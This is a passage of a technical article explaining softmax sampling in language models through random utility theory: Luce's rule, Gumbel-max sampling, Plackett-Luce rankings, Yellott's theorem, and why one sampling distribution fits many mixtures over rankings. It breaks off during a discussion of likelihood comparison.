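# Softmax sampling in language models as random utility choice, and what a mixture over rankings can show

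## Scores, sampled answers and random utility

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax rule converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random with those probabilities. Economists and psychologists have long used the same formula to describe how people choose among a handful of options. They also describe such choices in a second way, in which the chooser draws a ranking of the options at random from a collection of rankings and takes the top option. Both descriptions fit a language model that answers a multiple-choice question. The second may suggest that a model with varying answers holds several sets of preferences and moves between them. Judging that claim requires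 understanding what the formula does and what it means to say that a chooser has a ranking.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model scores each possible next token with a short calculation, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026) set out in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Every token in the vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands, has its own vector of the same length, fixed once training ends. To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant specific to that token. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-service assistant has the hidden vector (1.0, 0.5). The token that triggers an order lookup has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and the constant 0, so it scores 2.0 × 1.0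 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The token that denies the customer's request scores −1.0.

Machine-learning researchers call such a score a logit. The token's own vector is the same for every prompt, but the hidden vector changes with the prompt, so a token can score high after one text and low after another. Any change to the prompt, including a change to the list of options, can change every score.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

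$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of option $i$, the sum runs over all the options, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the developer or user sets.

If a prompt offers three options and asks for a single letter in reply, the letters A, B and C might have logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$, their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At $T = 0.5$, the logits are doubled to 4, 2 and 0 before exponentiating, which increases A's lead over B and C.

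| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same table because the common factor cancels. The odds of A against B are $\exp((2-1)/T)$, or about 2.7 to 1 at $T = 1$ and 7.4 to 1 at $T = 0.5$. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of A approaches 1, and as it rises without limit, each letter's probability approaches one third. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero because it divides by $T$. Software that accepts a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest score.

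The three-letter example leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. A real softmax covers every token, so some probability always goes to tokens other than the permitted letters. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments by printing a single letter, and measured how much of the probability fell on the permitted letters. Discarding draws of other tokens does not change the odds between A and B, which depend only on the scores of A and B, so the rescaled probabilities are again a softmax over the letters' scores of 2, 1 and 0. The example also leaves out top-k and top-p sampling, which many decoders use to drop the least likely tokens before drawing.

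### Why the same prompt gives different answers

To draw a letter, the software generates a number between 0 and 1. In the example at $T = 1$, a number below 0.665 gives A, a number from 0.665 up to 0.910 gives B, and anything higher gives C. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. Restarting the generator from the same seed, with everything else equal, gives the same letter again.

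So the run that prints C and the run that prints A can share the same model, prompt and three scores, and differ only in the number drawn. Over a thousand runs, we would expect about 665 As, give or take 15 or so. The model's sampling distribution is the set of probabilities of each answer, given a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings. An experimenter estimates it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

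Hydari and Iqbal list several sources of variation in answers other than the random draw. A provider that processes many users' requests in one batch can slightly change the low-level arithmetic, and so the probabilities, before any sampling. The provider may also route requests to a different version of the model, and a system with memory or document retrieval may assemble a different prompt for the same visible question. Counts of answers collected through a commercial service may therefore combine draws from several slightly different distributions, and the experimenter cannot always tell.

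### Menus, rankings and Luce's rule

A menu is the set of options from which one is chosen. In one of Buchanan and Foster's examples, the menu contains two portfolios, the first with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the second with 12% and 20%. Three options A, B and C can form four menus with at least two options, namely the three pairs and the full set.

A strict ranking puts the options in order without ties, and three options have six such rankings. A utility is a number attached to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give the ranking A, B, C. A chooser who followed that ranking would take A from the full menu every time. A sampled model does not, so any account of its answers in terms of preference has to include chance.

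Randomness can enter through the chooser's ranking of the options. A mixture over rankings is a probability distribution over strict orderings. For each choice, the chooser draws a ranking from this same distribution and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. The probability of choosing an option is the total probability of the rankings that place it above everything else on the menu. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) define this as the "random preference model" in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*.

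Suppose 60% of the cards list the options in the order A, B, C and the other 40% list them in the order C, B, A. From the full menu, the chooser takes A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, and never takes B, because B is not first on any card. If C is removed, the chooser takes B 40% of the time, because B is above A on the cards that had C first. Removing C therefore changes the odds of A against B from infinite to 3 to 2.

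Luce's rule excludes that kind of shift. It gives each option a fixed positive weight and makes choice probabilities proportional to the weights on every menu. With the running example's scores at $T = 1$, the weights are the exponentials 7.389, 2.718 and 1. On the menu of A and B alone, A gets probability 7.389/10.107, or 0.731, and B gets 0.269. The odds are 2.7 to 1, as they were with C present. This property, constant odds, means that the ratio of two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is on the menu.

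The psychologist Duncan Luce, after whom the rule is named, started from a condition called the choice axiom. The probability of choosing A from the full menu must equal the probability that the choice from that menu falls in a smaller set, say A and B, times the probability of choosing A when only the smaller set is on offer. In the example, 0.910 × 0.731 = 0.665, as the axiom requires. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that the axiom is equivalent to constant odds. They also restate Luce's theorem that, if both options in every pair have a positive probability of being chosen, the axiom holds exactly when some set of scores gives the choice probabilities on all menus through the exponential formula. Luce's rule is therefore equivalent to a softmax that gives each option the same score on every menu.

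Much of the literature calls constant odds "independence of irrelevant alternatives", or IIA. The economist Kenneth Arrow's principle of the same name is about choice without randomness. It says that if someone picks A from a menu, they still pick A when other options are removed. To avoid this ambiguity, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the term "odds independence".

Sampling from a softmax does not guarantee that a language model follows Luce's rule. The rule requires each option to have the same score on every menu, but a model computes new scores for each prompt, and the prompt includes the menu. Adding option C changes the prompt, which may change the logits of A and B and therefore the odds between them. Buchanan and Foster treat constant odds as a restriction to test rather than assuming the architecture guarantees them.

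### Two meanings of "random utility"

The phrase "random utility model" has a broad sense and a narrow one, and confusing them leads to mistakes. In the broad sense, it covers any choice rule expressible as a mixture over rankings, including the deck with two sorts of card. The name fits because drawing a ranking amounts to drawing a set of utilities that produces it.

In the narrow sense each option has one fixed score, every choice adds a fresh and separate piece of noise to each score, and the chooser takes the highest total. Buchanan and Foster use the phrase this way. They show that softmax sampling has the exact form

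$$U_i = u_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

where $u_i$ is the logit and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from one particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Suppose that in the running example at $T = 1$ the noise happens to be −0.3 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.2 for C. The totals are 1.7, 2.1 and 0.2, and the answer is B. Those totals also put the options in order: B, A, C. Every draw of the noise produces a ranking in this way, so the narrow model is a special case of the broad one.

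Buchanan and Foster write that independence of irrelevant alternatives "is implied by the random utility model". That is correct for their model, which has fixed scores and independent Gumbel noise. It is false for random utility in the broad sense, as the deck with two sorts of card shows, and in general independence of irrelevant alternatives fails even for fixed scores if the independent noise has another distribution, such as the normal. Whether a language model "violates random utility" because its odds shifted between menus therefore depends on which sense the writer means. Shifting odds rule out fixed scores with Gumbel noise, but they may be consistent with many mixtures over rankings.

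The word "logit" can also cause confusion. Hydari and Iqbal point out that "multinomial logit" in choice theory refers to the probabilities the softmax formula produces, while a logit in machine learning is the raw score that goes into the formula. Below, "logit" always means the score.

### Where the ideas came from

The noisy-score picture comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, whose 1927 "law of comparative judgment" treated each comparison as a contest between two fluctuating impressions. Luce proposed his axiom in 1957 and developed it in the book *Individual Choice Behavior* in 1959. Twenty years after proposing it, he still defended it as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". The deck of rankings comes from Block and Marschak (1959), *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a discussion paper published as a book chapter in 1960. The economist Daniel McFadden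 then made the theory usable on data. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) supplied the model that economists still fit to recover scores from observed choices. In a retrospective in Access Magazine, he credited Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, and described the randomness as a distribution of tastes, with people switching between alternatives at different points as costs change.

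The name "softmax" came from speech recognition, around 1990. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, Bridle wanted a neural network's outputs to be positive and sum to one, so that engineers could read them as class probabilities. He used the normalised exponential, which meets both conditions, keeps the scores in their original order and is a smooth version of picking the maximum, hence "soft max". Bridle cites no work on choice theory, but he does consider choosing a class at random according to the network's output probabilities, as a language model's sampler does with tokens.

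An economist who fits McFadden's model has to infer the scores from choices, but anyone can read a language model's scores directly if its weights are public, an advantage that Buchanan and Foster emphasise. Knowing the scores does not settle what the randomness represents. In McFadden's account, it can come from differences in taste between people, each of whom may have only one ranking. In 1995, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory in which the variation lies within each person. As Braga summarises it in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, each person has a set of preference orderings and makes each decision using one drawn at random from the set.

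For a language model, that would be a substantive claim about what the model contains. But the running example has only one set of scores, and its answers still come from a mixture over rankings. If a language model's answers fit a mixture over rankings, does that show the model has several sets of preferences?

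## Why Gumbel noise plus a maximum gives softmax

If we add independent Gumbel noise to each letter's score and choose the letter with the highest total, we choose each letter with exactly its softmax probability. This is why a single set of scores can produce a mixture over rankings. The proof uses only first-year calculus, and one further step gives the probability of every ranking of the letters, which is the whole mixture.

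### The proof

A Gumbel draw $g$ has the distribution function

$$P(g \le x) = \exp(-\exp(-x))$$

Nearly nine in ten draws fall between −1 and 3. The right tail is longer than the left, with about 5% of draws above 3 and only about 0.06% below −2. The usual way to generate a draw, given in Liu's (2025) lecture notes *The Gumbel-Max Trick and Lehmann Family*, is to take a random number $U$, uniform between 0 and 1, and compute $-\log(-\log U)$. The noise values in the earlier example, −0.3 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.2 for C, correspond to uniform numbers of about 0.259, 0.717 and 0.441.

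Let $X_i = u_i + T g_i$ be the noisy total for option $i$. Let $w_i = \exp(u_i/T)$, which is the weight that softmax gives the option, and let $W$ be the sum of the weights over all options. The total $X_i$ is at most $x$ exactly when $g_i$ is at most $(x - u_i)/T$, so its distribution function is

$$F_i(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-u_i)/T}\right) = \exp\left(-w_i e^{-x/T}\right)$$

and differentiating gives its density:

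$$f_i(x) = \frac{w_i}{T}\, e^{-x/T} \exp\left(-w_i e^{-x/T}\right)$$

Suppose that option $i$'s total comes to $x$. It is the highest if every other total is below $x$. Because the noise is independent across options, the probability of that is the product of the other options' distribution functions at $x$. Averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives

$$P(i \text{ is highest}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f_i(x) \prod_{j \ne i} F_j(x)\, dx$$

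Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Each rival $j$ contributes $-w_j e^{-x/T}$, and the density already contains $-w_i e^{-x/T}$, so the exponents add up to $-W e^{-x/T}$:

$$P(i \text{ is highest}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{w_i}{T}\, e^{-x/T} \exp\left(-W e^{-x/T}\right) dx$$

Now substitute $s = e^{-x/T}$. As $x$ runs from minus infinity to infinity, $s$ falls from infinity to 0, and $\frac{1}{T}e^{-x/T}dx$ becomes $-ds$. What remains is a standard integral:

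$$P(i \text{ is highest}) = w_i \int_0^{\infty} e^{-Ws}\, ds = \frac{w_i}{W} = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

This is the softmax formula. Ties can be ignored because they have probability zero under continuous noise. In *The Gumbel-Max Trick for Discrete Distributions*, Adams (2013) proves the case $T = 1$ in a few lines, and Liu's notes cover a general noise scale.

A raffle explains the result more clearly than the integral does. At $T = 1$, options A, B and C with scores of log 3, log 2 and 0 have weights of 3, 2 and 1. In the raffle, A has three tickets, B has two and C has one, and each ticket gets a separate Gumbel draw with no score added. Each of the six tickets is equally likely to have the highest draw, so A wins with probability 3/6, B with 2/6 and C with 1/6, which are the softmax probabilities.

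Giving A three tickets and no score is equivalent to giving it one ticket and a score of log 3. The highest of A's three Gumbel draws is below $x$ only if all three are, so its distribution function is $\exp(-3e^{-x})$, the cube of the function for a single draw. Adding log 3 to a single draw gives the same distribution function. With most other kinds of noise, the highest of three draws has a distribution with a different shape from that of a single draw, so no shift can make the two match.

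### Temperature is the size of the noise

In the total $u_i + T g_i$, temperature multiplies only the noise. A Gumbel draw has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.64 at $T = 0.5$ and 2.57 at $T = 2$. The gap between the scores of A and B is 1 in both cases, so the noise seldom reverses their order at the lower temperature but often does at the higher one.

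Dividing every total by the temperature $T$ does not change which total is highest. Given the same noise, a sampler that compares $u_i/T + g_i$ therefore picks the same letter as one that compares $u_i + T g_i$, so dividing the scores by the temperature is equivalent to multiplying the noise by it. Liu notes that the softmax result breaks down if some options get larger noise than others.

The formula also limits what anyone can learn from the answers alone. The logarithm of the odds of $i$ against $j$ is

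$$\log \frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \frac{u_i - u_j}{T}$$

An observer who counts 665 As, 245 Bs and 90 Cs can work out that A's score leads B's by about 1.00 and B's leads C's by about 1.00, in units of $T$. The observer can't determine the absolute level of the scores, because only differences affect the probabilities. The observer also can't determine the size of the gaps without knowing the temperature, because scores of 4, 2 and 0 at $T = 2$ give the same distribution as 2, 1 and 0 at $T = 1$. Collecting more answers doesn't help, since larger gaps with proportionally more noise always give the same distribution.

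### Sorting all the totals

Sorting the totals from highest to lowest gives a ranking of the options. With Gumbel noise, which option has the highest total is independent of how high that total is, and the probability of each ranking follows from this.

To see this, stop the integral in the proof at some value $x$ instead of letting it run to infinity. It then gives the probability that $i$ is highest and that its total is at most $x$:

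$$P(i \text{ is highest and } X_i \le x) = \frac{w_i}{W} \cdot \exp\left(-W e^{-x/T}\right)$$

The right-hand side is the probability that $i$ is highest times the probability that the highest total is at most $x$, so the two events are independent. Liu proves the same independence for a wider family of distributions that includes the Gumbel.

Consider the ranking A, B, C. A comes first with probability $w_A/W$. Whether A comes first depends on its own total and on the higher of the totals for B and C. It does not depend on which of those two letters has the higher total, because that is independent of how high the total is. Learning that A came first therefore tells us nothing about the order of B and C, and B beats C with the probability it would have if they were the only two letters, $w_B/(w_B + w_C)$. Hence

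$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + w_C} \cdot \frac{w_B}{w_B + w_C}$$

With more options the argument repeats after each removal. For a ranking that puts option $\pi_1$ first, $\pi_2$ second and so on down to $\pi_n$, the probability is

$$P(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n) = \prod_{r=1}^{n} \frac{w_{\pi_r}}{w_{\pi_r} + w_{\pi_{r+1}} + \cdots + w_{\pi_n}}$$

This is the Plackett-Luce distribution, named after Luce and R. L. Plackett, who published on it in 1975. The formula describes a chooser who picks a favourite by softmax, removes it, and picks again by softmax from the remaining options until none are left. The derivation shows that drawing a single noise value for each option gives rankings with the same probabilities, without repeated picking.

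For the running example at $T = 1$, the weights are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and the six rankings come out as follows.

| Ranking | First place | Second place, given the first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

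The probabilities of the two rankings with A first sum to 0.665, those with B first to 0.245 and those with C first to 0.090. These are the softmax probabilities for the full menu. The same rankings also give the correct probabilities for smaller menus. For example, A is above B in three rankings, with probabilities 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066. These sum to 0.731, which is the probability Luce's rule gives A when only A and B are available. A chooser who draws a ranking with these probabilities for each choice, and takes the highest-ranked available option, follows Luce's rule on all four menus.

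The mixture contains all six possible orders. The order of the scores, A, B, C, accounts for slightly less than half of the draws, and its reverse, C, B, A, turns up about once in 41. At $T = 0.5$ the share of A, B, C rises to 0.763, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 0.315. As the temperature rises without limit, the shares of all six orders approach one sixth. Changing only the temperature, with the same logits, can therefore make the mixture look like a nearly settled order or like six orders in equal parts.

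The real sampler covers the whole vocabulary, not just the three letters. Discarding the draws in which another token wins does not change the table's six probabilities, because the order of the letters is independent of the highest score among them.

Choosing one token requires only the top item in the ranking, but some programs need the full ranking. A language model's accuracy on a task often depends on the order of the worked examples in its prompt, and $n$ examples have $n!$ possible orders. *PLR* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) gives each example a score, adds Gumbel noise, sorts, and tests the resulting orders on the task. It then adjusts the scores to make the more successful orders more likely, and repeats.

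### Would other noise do?

The proof shows that Gumbel noise is sufficient for softmax, but not that it is necessary. Luce posed the question of necessity in 1959, and Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley soon found that Gumbel noise works. The mathematical psychologist John Yellott then proved that, under certain conditions, no other noise distribution produces softmax. His 1977 paper, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, uses the Gumbel distribution's older name, the double exponential.

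His theorem concerns a chooser who has one fixed score per option, adds noise to each score and takes the highest total. The noise must be independent and identically distributed across options, so that the distributions of the totals differ only by a shift. The difference between two noise values must also have a continuous distribution that covers the whole number line, which excludes noise confined to a finite range. The chooser must face every menu of two or more options drawn from a set of at least three, with the same scores each time. Under these conditions, the model produces exactly the choice probabilities that Luce's rule allows if and only if the noise is Gumbel. The Gumbel can have any location and scale, because adjusting the scores can compensate for both.

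Three options are necessary because choices between pairs do not determine the noise distribution. In a choice between two options, only the difference between their noise values matters. Luce's rule requires that difference to follow the logistic distribution, which noise other than the Gumbel can also produce. The simplest example is the mirror image of Gumbel noise, $-g$, which has its long tail on the left. Yellott also cites an example whose formula takes up at least a page, and considers it an implausible basis for a theory of choice.

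We can compare Gumbel noise with its mirror image and with normal noise of the same standard deviation, using the running example's scores at $T = 1$.

| Noise | A from the menu A, B | A, B and C from the full menu | Odds of A to B, without C | Odds of A to B, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.731 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Mirror-image Gumbel | 0.731 | 0.702, 0.245, 0.053 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
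| Normal | 0.709 | 0.657, 0.261, 0.082 | 2.44 | 2.52 |

With only two options, mirror-image Gumbel noise gives the same choice probabilities as Gumbel noise. Adding a third option, C, raises the odds of A against B from 2.72 to 2.87 under the mirrored noise, which violates Luce's rule that these odds stay constant. Normal noise, which Thurstone used, also shifts the odds, but only from 2.44 to 2.52. An experimenter would need many thousands of answers to detect a change that small, which helps explain why psychologists long treated Thurstone's and Luce's models as practically interchangeable.

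Yellott also found a condition weaker than Luce's rule that only the Gumbel satisfies. If someone chooses between coffee, tea and milk, and then chooses again with ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of ending up with coffee should not change. Among noisy-score models with separate noise for each serving, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this for every number of servings. The best of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as one draw shifted up by log 10, so all three drinks gain equally. The best of ten normal draws has a standard deviation of about 0.59 instead of 1, so differences in score matter more relative to the noise, and the favourite drink becomes more likely to be chosen.

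*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to conclude that if a softmax over more than two tokens comes from fixed scores plus independent, identically distributed noise, then the noise must be Gumbel. The proof treats the softmax as if it specified choices from every subset, or menu, of the tokens. But repeated answers to one prompt give choices from only one menu, and on one menu normal noise with slightly different scores can produce the same probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The theorem rules out such noise only if the scores stay the same from menu to menu, and whether they do in a language model is an open question.

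The independence of the noise across options matters just as much. Yellott points out that adding the same random amount to every total within a draw never changes which is highest. This makes the noise correlated across options, and the noise can have almost any distribution without affecting a single choice. He concludes that if the noise may be correlated, its distribution cannot be inferred from choices. The theorem also does not generalise neatly to other kinds of noise. Yellott had conjectured that choices among three options would always be enough to identify the noise, but in a follow-up paper he gave a counterexample with two different types of noise that no experiment on three options can tell apart. The result for the Gumbel still holds because the Gumbel's Fourier transform is never zero.

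### What samplers actually compute

The discussion so far covers which probabilities a noisy-score model produces. How software draws a token is a separate question. Inference engines, the programs that run a trained model and return its output, use more than one method.

Gumbel-max sampling implements the noisy-score description directly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a provider ran a model correctly, reports that most modern engines use it, including the open-source engine vLLM. In the procedure it describes, the engine first removes any tokens excluded by top-k or top-p sampling. It then draws a Gumbel value for every token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the logit and returns the token with the highest total. However, *FlashSampling / FMMS*, a write-up of a faster sampling program, says that vLLM uses a different routine for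 top-k and top-p sampling, based on rejecting unsuitable draws.

Gumbel-max is appealing because it is fast. Adams observed in 2013 that the trick draws from the softmax distribution without constructing it. A graphics processor (GPU) can split the vocabulary into blocks, find the highest noisy total in each block and then compare those totals, without adding up the exponentials of all the logits. The vLLM developers list avoiding an explicit softmax as a feature of the new sampler in *Model Runner V2*, a redesign that was still experimental when they announced it. Modular's engine goes further by adding the noise and picking the maximum in one GPU operation, according to its documentation page *gumbel sampling fused gpu*.

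The vocabulary of Qwen3-8B has 151,936 entries, so a Gumbel-max sampler that considers all of them draws 151,936 noise values to produce one token. It keeps the token with the largest sum of logit and noise and discards the rest without sorting them. A programmer who sorted all the sums would get a ranking drawn from the Plackett-Luce distribution. But the randomness in that ranking comes from the random number generator, which runs after the model has computed its logits. Karvonen and colleagues make use of this separation. When they gave two runs of a model the same random seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly, and the remaining differences came from small numerical errors in the logits.

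The earlier account of drawing a letter used inverse-transform sampling, the older method. It draws one uniform number between 0 and 1 and picks the letter whose segment of that interval contains the number. Karvonen and colleagues describe this method as a common alternative in some inference software.

This method attaches no noise to individual options, and its single number does not rank them. Suppose the number is 0.70. On the full menu it falls in B's segment, so the answer is B. Now remove C and keep the scores of A and B. A's segment grows to 0.731, the same number falls inside it, and the answer is A. No ranking can give this pair of answers, since a ranking that puts B above everything on the full menu must also put B above A. Every number between 0.665 and 0.731 has the same effect. With Gumbel-max sampling it cannot happen under fixed noise: if B has the highest of three totals,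 it still beats A after C has gone. (Whether real choices ever share their noise is a separate issue, which comes up below.)

The segments also depend on the order in which the software lists the tokens. If it lists C first, then B, then A, the number 0.70 gives A on the full menu. The order does not change the probabilities, which match those of Gumbel-max sampling on every menu. Someone who sees only the answers to separate questions, each with fresh randomness, cannot tell which method produced them.

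Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to know how a particular piece of text would have differed if the model had been edited before generating it. To find out, they hold the randomness fixed while the logits change, so the answer depends on the sampling method. They note that two methods can agree on every probability, both before and after the edit, and still disagree about what would have happened in a given case. They chose Gumbel-max partly because it satisfies a stability condition that inverse-transform sampling violates. Roughly, the edit can change the token to another only if it raises the other token's probability relative to the original's. They acknowledge that their reliance on Thurstone's model is mainly "an appeal to precedent", and that other methods with the same stability exist.

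The mixture over six rankings therefore correctly describes the running example's answers whichever sampler produced them, but the software can produce those answers without computing any ranking. An engineer could replace Gumbel-max sampling with inverse-transform sampling, and the letters would keep their probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the rankings were the model's own preferences, that change would have removed them without altering any of the model's weights.

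## Why one sampling distribution fits many mixtures over rankings

Answers to a single question always fit a mixture over rankings, whatever process produced them. This holds without a softmax or Gumbel noise, and it is as true of a weighted die as of a language model. With three or more options, many different mixtures fit the same answers equally well. A close fit to one sampling distribution is therefore no evidence that a model holds any particular set of rankings, or any rankings at all.

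### The proof for a single menu

Suppose a menu has $n$ options, and $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are any probabilities that sum to 1. For each option $i$, we choose a ranking that puts $i$ first and the other options in any order, and give that ranking probability $p_i$. A chooser who draws a ranking from this mixture and takes its top option picks $i$ with probability $p_i$, as required.

This construction works for probabilities from any source. A die with A on three faces, B on two and C on one gives probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. A deck of rankings that puts A, B and C first in those proportions reproduces them, even though the die has no preferences.

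An analyst can also split A's share among several cards headed by A. In general, a mixture reproduces the answers exactly when every option $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_{\pi \,:\, \pi_1 = i} q(\pi) = p_i$$

where $q(\pi)$ is the share of ranking $\pi$ and $\pi_1$ is the option it puts first. That makes $n$ equations for $n!$ unknown shares. Each share appears in only one equation, so $n! - n$ of them remain free. With three letters 3 shares are free, with four letters 20, and with five letters 115. With two letters none are free, because the shares of the rankings A, B and B, A must equal the two answer probabilities. Even there the fit is automatic, so the fact that only one mixture fits is no evidence for it.

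We can also see this geometrically. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, writes each deterministic chooser's choices as a list of zeros and ones. The choice probabilities that random utility can generate are exactly the weighted averages of those lists. On the single menu of A, B and C, the lists are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their weighted averages cover every distribution over the three letters.

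Stoye also gives a short proof that random utility is equivalent to McFadden and Richter's axiom of revealed stochastic preference. The axiom applies to any series of statements of the form "the choice from this menu falls in this subset", with repeats allowed. It requires that their probabilities add up to no more than the largest number of those statements that one deterministic chooser could make true. With one menu, this condition always holds, because the sum of the probabilities is an average of the number of statements each of the three deterministic choosers makes true, and an average never exceeds the largest value. Answers from one prompt would therefore always pass the test.

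### Same answers, different predictions

In the running example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 at $T = 1$, the Plackett-Luce mixture over all six rankings gives A, B and C their softmax probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Two much smaller decks do the same. Call the first the alphabetical mixture, because each card lists the letters after the top one in alphabetical order:

- A, B, C with a share of 0.665
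- B, A, C with a share of 0.245
- C, A, B with a share of 0.090

The reverse mixture lists them in the opposite order:

- A, C, B with a share of 0.665
- B, C, A with a share of 0.245
- C, B, A with a share of 0.090

The alphabetical and reverse mixtures have no ranking in common, yet each fits the answers perfectly, so we can't even tell from the answers which rankings are in the mixture. The two mixtures' predictions differ only when a letter is removed from the menu.

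| Mixture | A, B and C from the full menu | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Alphabetical | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.755 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Reverse | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.245 |

Consider the choice between A and B. Every card headed by A gives A, and every card headed by B gives B. That leaves the cards headed by C, which make up 0.090 of the deck and may have A or B in second place. So

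$$P(A \text{ over } B) = 0.665 + q(C, A, B)$$

and $q(C, A, B)$ can be anything from 0 to 0.090. The alphabetical mixture has it at 0.090, which gives 0.755. The reverse mixture has it at 0, which gives 0.665, and the Plackett-Luce mixture has it at 0.066, which gives 0.731. No mixture that fits the full menu can go outside the interval from 0.665 to 0.755, and every value inside it is possible.

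By the same reasoning, the probability of choosing any option $i$ over any option $j$ lies between $p_i$ and $1 - p_j$. The width of this interval is the total probability of all the other options. For A against B the width is only 0.090, because C is rare. For B against C the interval runs from 0.245 to 0.910, so the answers to the full question are not enough to determine which of the two would win more often. Under the reverse mixture, C beats B about three times in four, although B is the more common answer when all three letters are available. On a menu of ten equally likely options, the interval for any pair would run from 0.1 to 0.9.

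Economists call this partial identification. The data narrow a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value. In *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, Manski (2007) used observed choices to narrow down the distribution of types in a population, then used the result to predict choices in settings nobody had observed. One of his two applications assumes only that people have strict preferences, the same assumption behind the interval for A and B.

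The problem also arises in practice. A streaming service, for example, might want to know how often people would watch a film if the service added certain other titles to its catalogue. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) answers such questions by finding the largest and smallest values that any distribution of preferences consistent with the data allows. It also proves that reaching any value in that range takes at most two more types of preference than the number of restrictions the data impose. In the three-letter example the data impose two independent restrictions, since the third probability follows from the other two, so four rankings are enough. Moving 0.024 from C, A, B to C, B, A in the alphabetical mixture produces a mixture of four rankings that still gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on the full menu, and now gives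 A over B 73.1% of the time, as the softmax formula does.

Assuming independent Gumbel noise and fixed scores narrows the interval to a single value, 0.731, but the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption. Choices from the smaller menus would add information about the mixture. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) attributes to Block and Marschak the result that, for three options, choices from every menu determine the mixture uniquely. The interval itself is valid only if the chooser draws from the same mixture over rankings whichever options are available. A language model's scores for A and B may change when C is removed from the prompt, so the observed share of A could fall outside the interval.

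Asking the same question more often locates the ends of the interval more precisely but leaves its width at 0.090. The standard error of the estimate of A's probability falls from about 0.015 with 1,000 answers to about 0.0005 with a million. The logits of an open-weight model give the probabilities exactly, as infinitely many answers would, and the same decks still fit them.

### What likelihood and BIC can compare

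Statisticians often choose between models by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Suppose 1,000 runs produced 665 As, 245 Bs and 90 Cs. A model that predicts probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ has the log-likelihood

$$\ell = 665 \log p_A + 245 \log p_B + 90 \log p_C$$

The log-likelihood is highest, at about −832.6, when the predictions equal the observed shares. No model that treats the answers as independent draws from one distribution can exceed this value. The single softmax and the alphabetical and reverse mixtures all reach it.

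A researcher who suspects that a language model switches between sets of preferences might prefer a mixture of softmaxes, which is a weighted average of several softmax rules, each with its own scores. Scheid and colleagues note that, when one decision-maker chooses repeatedly, the components can represent hidden states such as mood or intent. For example, a model might use each of two components with probability 0.5, one giving the options probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and the other giving 0.43, 0.44 and 0.13. The averages are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the log-likelihood is −832.6 again.

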